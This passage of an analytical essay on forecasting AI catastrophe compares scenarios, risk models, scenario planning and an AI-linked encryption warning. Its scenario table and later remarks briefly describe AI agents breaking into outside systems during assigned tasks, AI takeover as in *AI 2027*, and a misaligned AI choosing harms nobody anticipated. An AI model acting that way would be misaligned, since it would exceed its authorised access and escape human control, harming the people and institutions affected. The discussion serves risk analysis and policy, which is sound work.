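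So the experts, who were more worried about AI, had also been less wrong about its progress. That is not enough reason to side with them on catastrophe, because over all the resolved questions, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no clear link between people's accuracy and their views on long-run risk.

The mistake about progress can also explain only part of the gap between the sceptics and the worried group. LEAP's experts think that rapid progress makes a catastrophe by 2100 about five times as likely as slow progress does. If a sceptic at 0.1 per cent multiplied her estimate by five to correct her mistake about speed, she would reach 0.5 per cent, still a fiftieth of the worried group's 25 per cent. This comparison is rough because the two studies define the disaster differently. Most of the gap must come from beliefs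 about what powerful AI would do and how well people would respond, which a mathematics competition doesn't test.

Waiting won't help much either. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.3 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030, another gives 10 per cent, and a reader trusts them equally. The first forecaster has then given a safe outcome a 99.7 per cent chance and the second 90 per cent, so if 2030 passes safely, the odds that the first was right become 99.7 to 90. The reader's probability that the first was right should rise only from 50 per cent to about 53.

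Forecasts of smaller events can be checked sooner. By the end of 2031, it should be clear whether AI has caused a disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, and how much Americans lost to cybercrime. Those results could show whether a forecaster consistently over- or underestimates the harm AI does. They would be weaker evidence about the accuracy of her estimate for 2100, because a person can be right about fraud and power failures and wrong about whether anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

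## What the scenarios have in common and where they differ

The table compares the eight cases.

| Scenario | Has any of it happened? | Can anyone count the cases? | Who chooses the harm? | Most important unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with AI agents | Yes, all of it | Only detected ones | People | What share investigators detect |
| Cyberterrorism | Attacks on water and power, probably by states | Those with visible effects | People | Whether a capable group wants a catastrophe |
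| AI-assisted pandemic | Only tests and laboratory trials | No attacks to count | People | How often laboratory skill leads to an attack |
| AI advice in a nuclear crisis | Simulations, and false alarms without AI | Only near misses | People, on an AI's advice | How far leaders follow the advice |
| Agents breaking into outside systems | Yes, with limited damage | Only disclosed ones | AI agents, during tasks that people set | Whether small incidents predict large ones |
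| Takeover as in *AI 2027* | Some of the early technical progress | Milestones, but no takeover | AI systems | What goals training produces |
| Slow loss of influence | People delegate some decisions | No clear event to count | Nobody | Whether people could take decisions back |
| Seizure of power | Coups without AI | Past coups, none with AI | People | What a few people would do with the opportunity |

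Scenarios of espionage, attacks on utilities and break-ins by AI agents are the most likely to yield useful forecasts soon. Many cases stay hidden, but new ones turn up every few months, and it's easy to write questions about them with clear answers, such as whether agents acting without orders will do more than $100 million of damage to a single organisation before 2028. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance to each of 40 such questions, and the answers don't depend on one another. If her estimates are right, about 12 of the events will happen, and almost certainly between 6 and 18. If only four happen, her estimates were too high.

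Forecasters can't yet check the outcomes of the pandemic scenario and *AI 2027*, but they can check some of the steps, such as how trained scientists perform with AI in a laboratory trial, or when AI can finish a software project that takes people weeks. The other three scenarios are harder to check this way. A forecaster could predict how many armies will buy an AI adviser, but that wouldn't show what a frightened president would do with its advice.

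A government that considered only forecasts it could check would focus on harms that are already happening, and might neglect ones that could be far worse, such as a nuclear war. Testing AI models alone won't make those harms predictable, because none of the unknowns in the last column depends only on what the models can do.

### Progress during the forecast

AI capability still affects every row of the table, and it keeps changing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, includes four paths that AI could take by 2030. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, developed them. More than 100 experts worked on the report, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*.

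| Path | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but makes mistakes and needs a lot of help | Airliner speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that struggles to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power about every two years |
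| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work and pursues broad goals by itself | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The report treats all four scenarios as plausible and gives no probabilities. Comparisons with other technologies show why it is hard to choose between them. For example, an engineer in 1960 who had seen aircraft speeds rise for thirty years would have been wrong to expect the trend to continue.

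Forecasts of catastrophe depend heavily on which path the forecaster expects AI to take. LEAP's median forecast for 2100 was 2 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 per cent if it can match the best people at mental and physical work. The slower condition resembles the second path, and the faster one goes slightly beyond the fourth, in which AI still mostly lags at physical tasks. A forecaster who accepts both figures and gives the slower world an 80 per cent chance and the faster one 20 per cent gets a total of 3.6 per cent. If she swaps the weights, the total rises to 8.4 per cent, even though she thinks each world is as dangerous as before.

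Evidence about the path also goes out of date quickly. According to the Safety Report, the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time had reached 2.5 hours in 2025 and was doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, reaching 16 hours would take nearly 19 months. But in May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough.

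The cost of a given capability is uncertain as well. Studies estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of about three each year, with a plausible range of two to six. Over four years, a factor of two compounds to 16 and a factor of six to almost 1,300. A model that costs $100 million to train today would then cost about $6 million at the slower rate or about $77,000 at the faster. A criminal group might struggle to raise $6 million but could easily raise $77,000.

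New capabilities also spread at different speeds. Software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release. Medical AI that matches doctors' diagnostic accuracy in studies often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Hackers don't need regulatory approval, so a new capability could affect espionage within weeks. The same capability could take a decade to change how a government works. A forecaster who knew exactly when AI would become capable enough for all eight scenarios would still have to give them different dates.

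### Harms that worsen one another

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) examines what could happen if several of these harms came together. Its three claims are that AI will cause several distinct harms, that their interactions will make the total much worse than the sum of the individual harms, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this a polycrisis and argues only that it is plausible enough to deserve study.

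His main argument is that one harm can weaken society's ability to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, which weakens the state. Repeated attacks could use up money and staff, as Covid-19 did in Britain, where the health system had little capacity for anything else at the pandemic's peak. Rich people who can buy protection have less reason to fix the problem, and disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what the problem is. Some of these effects could reinforce themselves. If disinformation damages the economy, people who lose their jobs may become more willing to believe more disinformation.

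In this account, the earlier harms could lead to the outcomes in the last three rows of the table. Bales thinks a polycrisis could leave a few people with extreme power, or leave AI systems running society with nobody in control. An AI takeover would also be easier in such a world because AI systems would already have a lot of power and people would be less able to organise against them. His account resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, though hers needs a final shock to cause the collapse.

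Bales acknowledges that harms can also reduce one another, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. He leaves such cases aside because he wants to understand how things could go badly wrong. Leaving them aside is a fair way to show that a polycrisis could happen, but it doesn't show that interactions between harms make things worse on average.

An invented example shows how much a link between two risks can matter. Over the next ten years, a country has a 20 per cent chance of a cyberattack that cripples its hospitals and a 10 per cent chance of an AI-assisted epidemic. If the two are independent, the chance of both is

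0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, or 2 per cent.

But the same AI model might help both groups of attackers, and an outbreak would be harder to contain if hospitals couldn't use their computers. Suppose the chance of an epidemic is 30 per cent if the cyberattack happens. The chance of both is then

0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6 per cent,

three times as high.

The country is more likely to suffer both disasters, but the chance of at least one falls from 28 per cent (20 + 10 − 2) to 24 per cent (20 + 10 − 6). If the overall chance of an epidemic is still 10 per cent, it must be only 5 per cent when there is no cyberattack, so the country is also more likely to escape both.

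The calculation changes if the original 10 per cent was a forecast for a country whose hospitals were working normally. The overall chance of an epidemic is then 14 per cent (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.10), and the chance of at least one disaster is again 28 per cent. Published forecasts seldom specify whether a figure is the overall chance of an event or its chance under normal conditions.

The damage can rise even when neither disaster becomes more likely. If each did $100 billion of damage and they never affected each other, the expected damage would be $30 billion. Now suppose that the two together would do $500 billion, because patients couldn't get treatment. With a 14 per cent chance of the cyberattack alone, 4 per cent of the epidemic alone and 6 per cent of both, the expected damage is

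0.14 × 100 + 0.04 × 100 + 0.06 × 500 = $48 billion.

Espionage could create a link of this kind if spies stole the weights of a dangerous model and gave them to people who removed its safeguards. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* carries a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report on security at the leading AI companies. Two unnamed people said the companies are at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels, which would mean they could stop criminal syndicates at best, but not a state's hackers. Reuters couldn't verify this.

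Some scenarios could prevent or delay others. For example, a nuclear war that destroyed chip factories would probably delay an AI takeover for years. So nobody can work out the total risk by adding or multiplying the risks of individual scenarios without knowing how they are related.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can lead people to prevent the disaster it predicts, and the warning then looks like a false alarm. A well-known example is the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. In the 1990s, experts warned that banks, power stations and other essential services might fail. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion on the problem. When the date came, there were few serious failures.

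The bug was real. In Sheffield, it caused a hospital computer to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women and give more than 150 of them wrong results from Down's syndrome screening. But people still disagree about how much of the spending was necessary. Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin point out that countries and small businesses that did little to prepare also had few serious problems. Defenders reply that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that suppliers had already fixed. Both sides may be partly right, because some systems needed repair in advance while others could have been fixed after they failed.

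The quiet New Year is weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose an expert had predicted a 40 per cent chance of disaster without repairs and 2 per cent with them, while a sceptic had predicted 1 per cent without repairs and almost zero with them. Once people had made the repairs, the expert would give a quiet night a 98 per cent chance and the sceptic nearly 100, so the outcome hardly favours either of them.

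The same will be true of many warnings about AI. If developers tighten their safeguards against biological misuse and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, or there may never have been an attacker. Forecasters can help by stating in advance what they expect with and without the defence. Researchers can then look at organisations that didn't adopt it, such as water utilities that left their controllers connected to the internet. As with Y2K, though, these organisations may differ in other ways from the ones that adopted the defence.

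### The encryption warning of December 2026

The work of replacing much of the world's encryption has only partly begun. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, used Y2K to explain its size. According to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*, he compared it to having to touch every piece of software that communicates over the internet.

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Metz explains in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that the security of encryption depends on mathematical problems that would take far too long to solve. Breaking 2048-bit RSA, which protects online banking, would take many trillions of years. An AI system that is good at mathematics might find a shortcut. Over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2026, rumours spread that Anthropic's AI had found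 one for RSA. On 30 November, the company said that its AI had found a weakness in a more specialised kind of encryption, and that the weakness was only theoretical.

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies, together with advances in quantum computing, were a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that a US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published. The NSA told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger encryption. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA also said operators should isolate and monitor any system they couldn't fix at once.

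The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They didn't name the affected encryption, and said they expected criminals and hostile states to get similar AI capabilities, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Whitehouse called the discovery "valid" and said it related to algorithms in current use. He also said about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had stronger protection. His confirmation is useful because it doesn't come from an AI company, but outsiders still can't judge how serious the weakness is.

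A threat can be significant without being immediate, because upgrades take years and spies can store encrypted data until they are able to read it. Some secrets will be exposed if

years to finish the upgrade + years the secrets must last > years until someone breaks the encryption.

Britain plans to complete its upgrade by 2035, about nine years after the warning. If a secret has to last ten years, a break at any time in the next 19 years could therefore do harm. NCSC chief Richard Horne advised organisations to keep to the existing timetable, which requires the most important work to be done by 1 January 2031. The new encryption isn't certain to be safe either, since the theoretical weakness Anthropic reported was in encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

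### Had anyone listed it?

Governments had expected any threat to today's encryption to come from quantum computers. President Trump signed an order on this threat in June 2026. The summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) attributes the threat to quantum computing, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, to upgrade high-value systems. An October notice in the NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026), published two months before the agency warned about AI, also refers to quantum threats.

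The catalogues of AI risk came close to describing AI that breaks encryption, but they weren't specific. Chin's category of cyber offence is broad enough to include it. Bales discusses AI that finds weaknesses in digital systems but doesn't mention weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. He says his list isn't complete, and the Safety Report says the same of its chapter on risks. When Whitehouse was asked in 2025 for the most under-appreciated AI threat in cybersecurity, he named AI that reveals more weaknesses than people can deal with, according to The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*, but he was talking about software in general.

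CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that, after the NSA's warning, he said the discovery, even if unexpected, was broadly "in the set of scenarios that we were contemplating". He may well be right, since intelligence agencies don't publish everything they consider. But it's easy to say this afterwards, and a category as broad as "AI finds weaknesses" would cover almost any surprise in cybersecurity. The preparations for quantum computers were more useful than that because they had already produced replacement encryption and a timetable, and a defence can work against a cause its designers didn't have in mind.

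A forecaster can leave room for scenarios that nobody has listed, but she has to guess how much. If three of the last ten serious surprises had not been on any list, she might assume that unlisted scenarios make up 30 per cent of the danger. If the listed scenarios totalled 7 per cent, her overall estimate would then be 10 per cent (7 / 0.7). If she decided to count the encryption discovery as a fourth unlisted surprise, the estimate would rise to about 11.7 per cent (7 / 0.6), even though she had learned nothing new about the discovery.

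## Ways to decide without a trusted probability

Officials have to decide how much to spend on safeguards while experts' forecasts disagree widely. In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't base decisions on such forecasts. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes and no comparable theory of how they would happen. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement.

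They also argue that a government can't legitimately restrict what people may do without giving them reasons they can examine, and that an expert's feeling that the risk is about 10 per cent isn't such a reason. They prefer policies that help even if the existential risk turns out to be negligible. Taking water controllers off the internet would probably qualify, since ordinary hackers already attack them.

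Critics often reply that refusing to state a probability only hides it. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. Judged by expected cost, it is worth buying if the disaster's yearly chance is above 0.1 per cent. An official who rejects it on expected cost is acting as if the chance were lower, whether or not she says so.

The reply is right about the official, but it doesn't make the experts' estimates any better. If credible estimates run from 0.01 to 1 per cent, they fall on both sides of the threshold, so the official can't use them to decide. If the safeguard cost $50 billion a year, the threshold would be 5 per cent. Every estimate would be below that, so the official could decline the safeguard without knowing which one was right.

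### Splitting a threat into steps

One way to improve on a bare guess is to break it into smaller questions, some of which have data behind them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each case they multiplied four numbers:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

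In an invented example, 20 groups each attack a country's power grid once every two years. One attempt in 500 succeeds, and each success causes $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is 20 × 0.5 × 0.002 × $20 billion, or $400 million a year. If AI doubled all four numbers, the expected damage would be 16 times as high.

Murray and colleagues started with a scenario in which attackers get little or no help from AI, using case studies and figures from police, government agencies and security firms. They split an attack into stages that must all succeed, such as getting into the network, moving between machines and causing the damage. They estimated the chance of success at each stage, assuming that the previous stage had worked.

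The researchers then linked the numbers to two tests of AI models. Cybench has 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The researchers asked experts how likely an attacker would be to get through a given stage with an AI that could solve a particular puzzle but nothing harder, rather than how much AI will help criminals in general. When a new model scores higher, an analyst can look up the matching estimate without questioning the experts again.

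Experts gave a best guess and a range for each number. A computer took one expert's ranges, drew a value from each, and multiplied the values together. Repeating this many times with different experts produced a spread of damage estimates.

With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine cases. It fell for state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, which is hard to believe and is partly explained by a fault in the estimates. Nine human experts supplied figures for only one case, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. These simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which can lower an average even when the typical case gets worse. If nine attacks cost $1 million each and a tenth costs $91 million, the average is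 $10 million. Estimating every attack at $2 million doubles the typical loss but reduces the average by 80 per cent.

In the one case that both people and the AI estimated, the increase in risk could be more than ten times as large using the human estimates as using the AI's. Two of the other cases are attacks on infrastructure by hackers as capable as the leading state services, so the results most relevant to a power grid come from experts simulated by the AI. One human expert checked those results for implausible values. The simulated experts estimated that AI in 2025 couldn't yet help much with sophisticated attacks on a large facility, but that an AI able to solve all the test problems probably could. Some months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial system.

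Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They published the numbers so that experts could point to specific estimates they disagree with, which wouldn't be possible if the estimates were words like "serious".

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what such models still lack. Murray is a co-author, so this isn't an outside review, but it is frank about the models' limits. Nobody can check a model of catastrophe against catastrophes that haven't happened. The models cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so their totals may be lower bounds. Most describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, although real attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.

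The workshop also discussed links between the steps, since an AI that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. A model with ten numbers has 45 pairs that might be linked, and experts would struggle to estimate every link. Adding detail can therefore make a model look more accurate than it is.

Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models and checking whether they rank the options in the same order. One model might estimate yearly damage at $100 million and another at $1 billion, yet both might show that disconnecting controllers prevents more damage than training staff. That agreement would be enough to choose between the two measures, but not to decide whether the risk is low enough to release an AI system. It would also be weak evidence if both models relied on the same assumption.

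### Belief and plausibility

Using a risk model still means putting numbers on what we don't know. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting that ignorance separately. Its example is a six-sided die with three known faces, one with a star and two blank, and three unknown faces.

How likely is a star? There are three reasonable answers:

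- Only one face definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6. Lohn calls this belief.
- Two faces definitely don't have one, which leaves four that could. The plausibility of a star is therefore 4/6.
- One of the three faces you have seen has a star. If the hidden faces are like the visible ones, the probability is 1/3.

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three hidden faces. Belief, plausibility and probability would be the same number if you saw those faces.

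To apply this to AI, Lohn would have officials ask experts two questions besides the usual one about probability. How strong is the evidence that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? The answers are shares of 1, and whatever remains is ignorance. Probability depends only on the balance between the two kinds of evidence:

probability = evidence for / (evidence for + evidence against).

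Two experts can therefore both say 0.25 and mean very different things.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm evidence | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Near-total ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

Suppose two experts each put the chance of a catastrophe at one in four. The first has all the information she needs, while the second knows almost nothing and bases his estimate on that. An official advised by the first expert should consider paying for protection. If the advice comes from the second, the official might do better to pay for research, because a small amount of new evidence could change his estimate a lot. This approach fails if the catastrophe could arrive before the research is finished.

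Lohn also applies the idea to the 2023 study of sceptics and worried experts, whose probabilities differed by a factor of 250. Both groups could have had the same belief, 0.0005, if the sceptics thought they had strong evidence against a catastrophe and the worried group thought there was hardly any evidence either way. Their disagreement would then be about how strong the evidence for safety is. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked them the extra questions, and Lohn thinks the two groups' reasons suggest that their beliefs differed.

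The method becomes more complicated when an analyst combines several experts' answers. For example, one expert might assign 15 per cent belief to a catastrophe and another 20 per cent. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32, and the plausibility is 1 because neither expert has evidence against a catastrophe. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, the result depends on how the analyst handles the conflict. Dempster's rule spreads the conflict over the other outcomes, which makes belief and plausibility both about 0.04. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32.

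So the same two percentages can produce a belief anywhere from 3 to 32 per cent. Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming and that some combinations give paradoxical results. He also accepts that people have more practice estimating probabilities than estimating the strength of evidence.

Any disaster that nobody understands will have a plausibility close to 1, and a government can't prepare fully for all of them. Belief and plausibility are more useful for finding out why two advisers disagree than for dividing up a budget.

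### Stories for underwriters

People can ask Lohn's questions only about a catastrophe they have thought of, and they tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that could happen. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) suggest that one group should invent detailed catastrophes and a separate group should price them as insurers would.

The idea comes from American terrorism insurance. The government sends insurers a description of an invented attack on a city, with a date, a street corner and a map of the area affected. The insurers estimate what they would have to pay for damaged buildings, lost business and injured workers. No such attack has happened, so they can't look up past claims.

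For AI, an agency would write a story about a catastrophe and pass it to a group of underwriters, who would estimate the yearly chance of such an event and the loss if it occurred, while keeping track of real incidents. The agency would add the result to its estimate of the total risk and publish both the story and the figures. It would repeat the process until another story no longer seemed worth the cost.

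Suppose the underwriters estimate that one scenario has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and would cause a loss of $200 billion. It adds $2 billion a year to the expected damage. If an analyst who looked only at past events would have had a 30 per cent chance of thinking of it anyway, the exercise has uncovered, on average, $1.4 billion a year of expected damage that she would have missed.

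Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and underwriters separate because people who spend weeks writing about a disaster may come to fear it too much. Underwriters who have seen many such stories can give a new one a low probability. *Business Blackout*, which describes a cyberattack on American power stations, also combines a detailed story with loss estimates, but a single project produced both.

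Separation may not be enough, because the underwriters still read the story. Detail can mislead even professionals, as it did the forecasters who were asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland. To check for this, researchers could show a third group only the outcome. If the underwriters rated the full story as more likely than the third group rated the outcome alone, the detail would have misled someone.

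The detail is also a problem, because an attack on one street corner at eleven o'clock on a particular morning has practically no chance of happening exactly as written. The underwriters have to price all the attacks that resemble it, and the total depends on how close the resemblance must be. If one underwriter prices attacks on that city and another prices attacks on any large city, their figures will differ even if they agree about the risk of terrorism.

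The insurance exercise is also only a partial precedent, because the underwriters mainly estimate losses, not probabilities. Nobody can tell whether their prices were right until a catastrophe happens. The mathematical model in *Dark Speculation* assumes that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero. If the underwriters consistently guess too high, each new story adds to the error in the total.

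Carpenter and colleagues also mention that attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new method, but their model treats attacks as independent. They add that a misaligned AI might choose a harm that people hadn't written about, and that terrorists could learn from published stories. Keeping some stories secret would reduce that risk, but would make it harder for experts to share what they know.

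A scenario can be useful even if its cost estimate is wrong, because it may show where someone could have prevented the disaster. In *Business Blackout*, a rule requiring companies to report unusual network traffic might have exposed the attackers' plot. A government can see this without knowing the probability of a 15-state blackout.

### Five futures with no odds

Scenario planners also leave out probabilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for British officials to test their policies against, and does not estimate how likely each one is.

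The office built its first set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five factors that were both important and highly uncertain. Each factor had two extreme outcomes, which made 32 possible combinations. The team removed the internally inconsistent combinations, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

For the 2026 set, the office kept most of this but treated job losses and the spread of AI as separate uncertainties. The six are now how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, what it does to jobs, and how far countries cooperate.

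| Future | What AI can do in 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks | Few people use AI extensively, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | The same | AI spreads widely, and security measures struggle with many harms |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | The economy booms, new jobs appear, and international standards keep AI mostly secure |
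| Transformation Economy | The same | AI replaces many workers, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks | Countries race, safety suffers, and misaligned AI poses severe risks |

The pairs are the most useful part of the set. AI is equally capable in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but only one of the two countries copes. An official who plans only for different speeds of progress would miss this difference. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published five scenarios that also range from a plateau in AI progress to a take-off.

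The British futures include no new UK government policy, so that officials can add one and see what changes. For example, a plan might give every small water company an AI security tool made by an American firm. In Slow Burn, the plan would probably work. In Open Frontier, attackers could download models nearly as good and practise against the tool. In Transformation Economy, the water companies might depend on a foreign supplier that could raise its prices. In Take-Off, nobody could be sure the tool was trustworthy. Officials might keep the plan but also pay for staff to practise running the pumps by hand, which would help in all five futures.

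The office argues that collecting data or calculating probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. That is too strong, since the laboratory trial with novices slightly narrowed one uncertainty. The office also forecasts that AI will keep improving and that a few large companies will continue to dominate its development. These forecasts may well be right, but officials who use the five futures as a common baseline will all make the same assumptions.

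If a policy works in four futures but fails badly in Take-Off, the decision to accept that risk still depends on how likely Take-Off is. The officials will have a view about this even if nobody writes it down. Scenario planning works best when they can find an affordable measure that helps in every future.

### A grid budget decided in two ways

Suppose a government wants to protect the power grid in the earlier example, where the expected damage from cyberattacks is $400 million a year. It can buy AI monitoring for $50 million a year, which would halve an attacker's chance of success. It can also spend $60 million a year on spare transformers and crews trained to restart the grid, which would reduce the damage from a successful attack by a quarter.

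With a quantitative risk model, the comparison looks like this, in millions of dollars a year:

| Purchase | Cost | Expected damage | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Monitoring | 50 | 200 | 150 |
| Spares and crews | 60 | 300 | 40 |
| Both | 110 | 150 | 140 |

Each purchase is worth making by itself, but buying only the monitoring is best. Once monitoring has halved the expected damage, the spares save only another $50 million, less than they cost.

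Scenario planners would test the same purchases against the five futures. Monitoring should work well in Slow Burn and Augmented Growth. In Open Frontier, attackers might learn to avoid it. If it then reduced their chance of success by only a tenth, it would save $40 million, which is less than it costs. In Take-Off, the government might not trust the AI that does the monitoring. Spare transformers would help in every future, because a damaged grid needs them whoever caused the damage. They would also help after a storm, which the risk model leaves out. The planners would therefore buy the spares first, then pay for monitoring for as long as it seemed to work.

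Under both methods, doing something is better than doing nothing, but the methods give different answers about the spares. The model's case against buying both monitoring and spares is very weak. If one attack in 400 succeeded instead of one in 500, the expected damage would be $500 million, the spares would save $62.5 million on top of what monitoring saves, and buying both would be the best option. Nobody can measure the success rate of such rare attacks well enough to tell those two rates apart. The planners' reason for buying spares doesn't depend on the difference, so the government should probably buy both.

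But the planners can't tell from the five futures how many spares to buy. All five might look better with the spares than without, even if the spares cost $1 billion a year. The risk model estimates the damage from cyberattacks at $400 million a year. Even if the spares prevented all of it, they would be worth the money only if that estimate was too low by a factor of at least 2.5, or if they also saved $600 million a year in storms and accidents.
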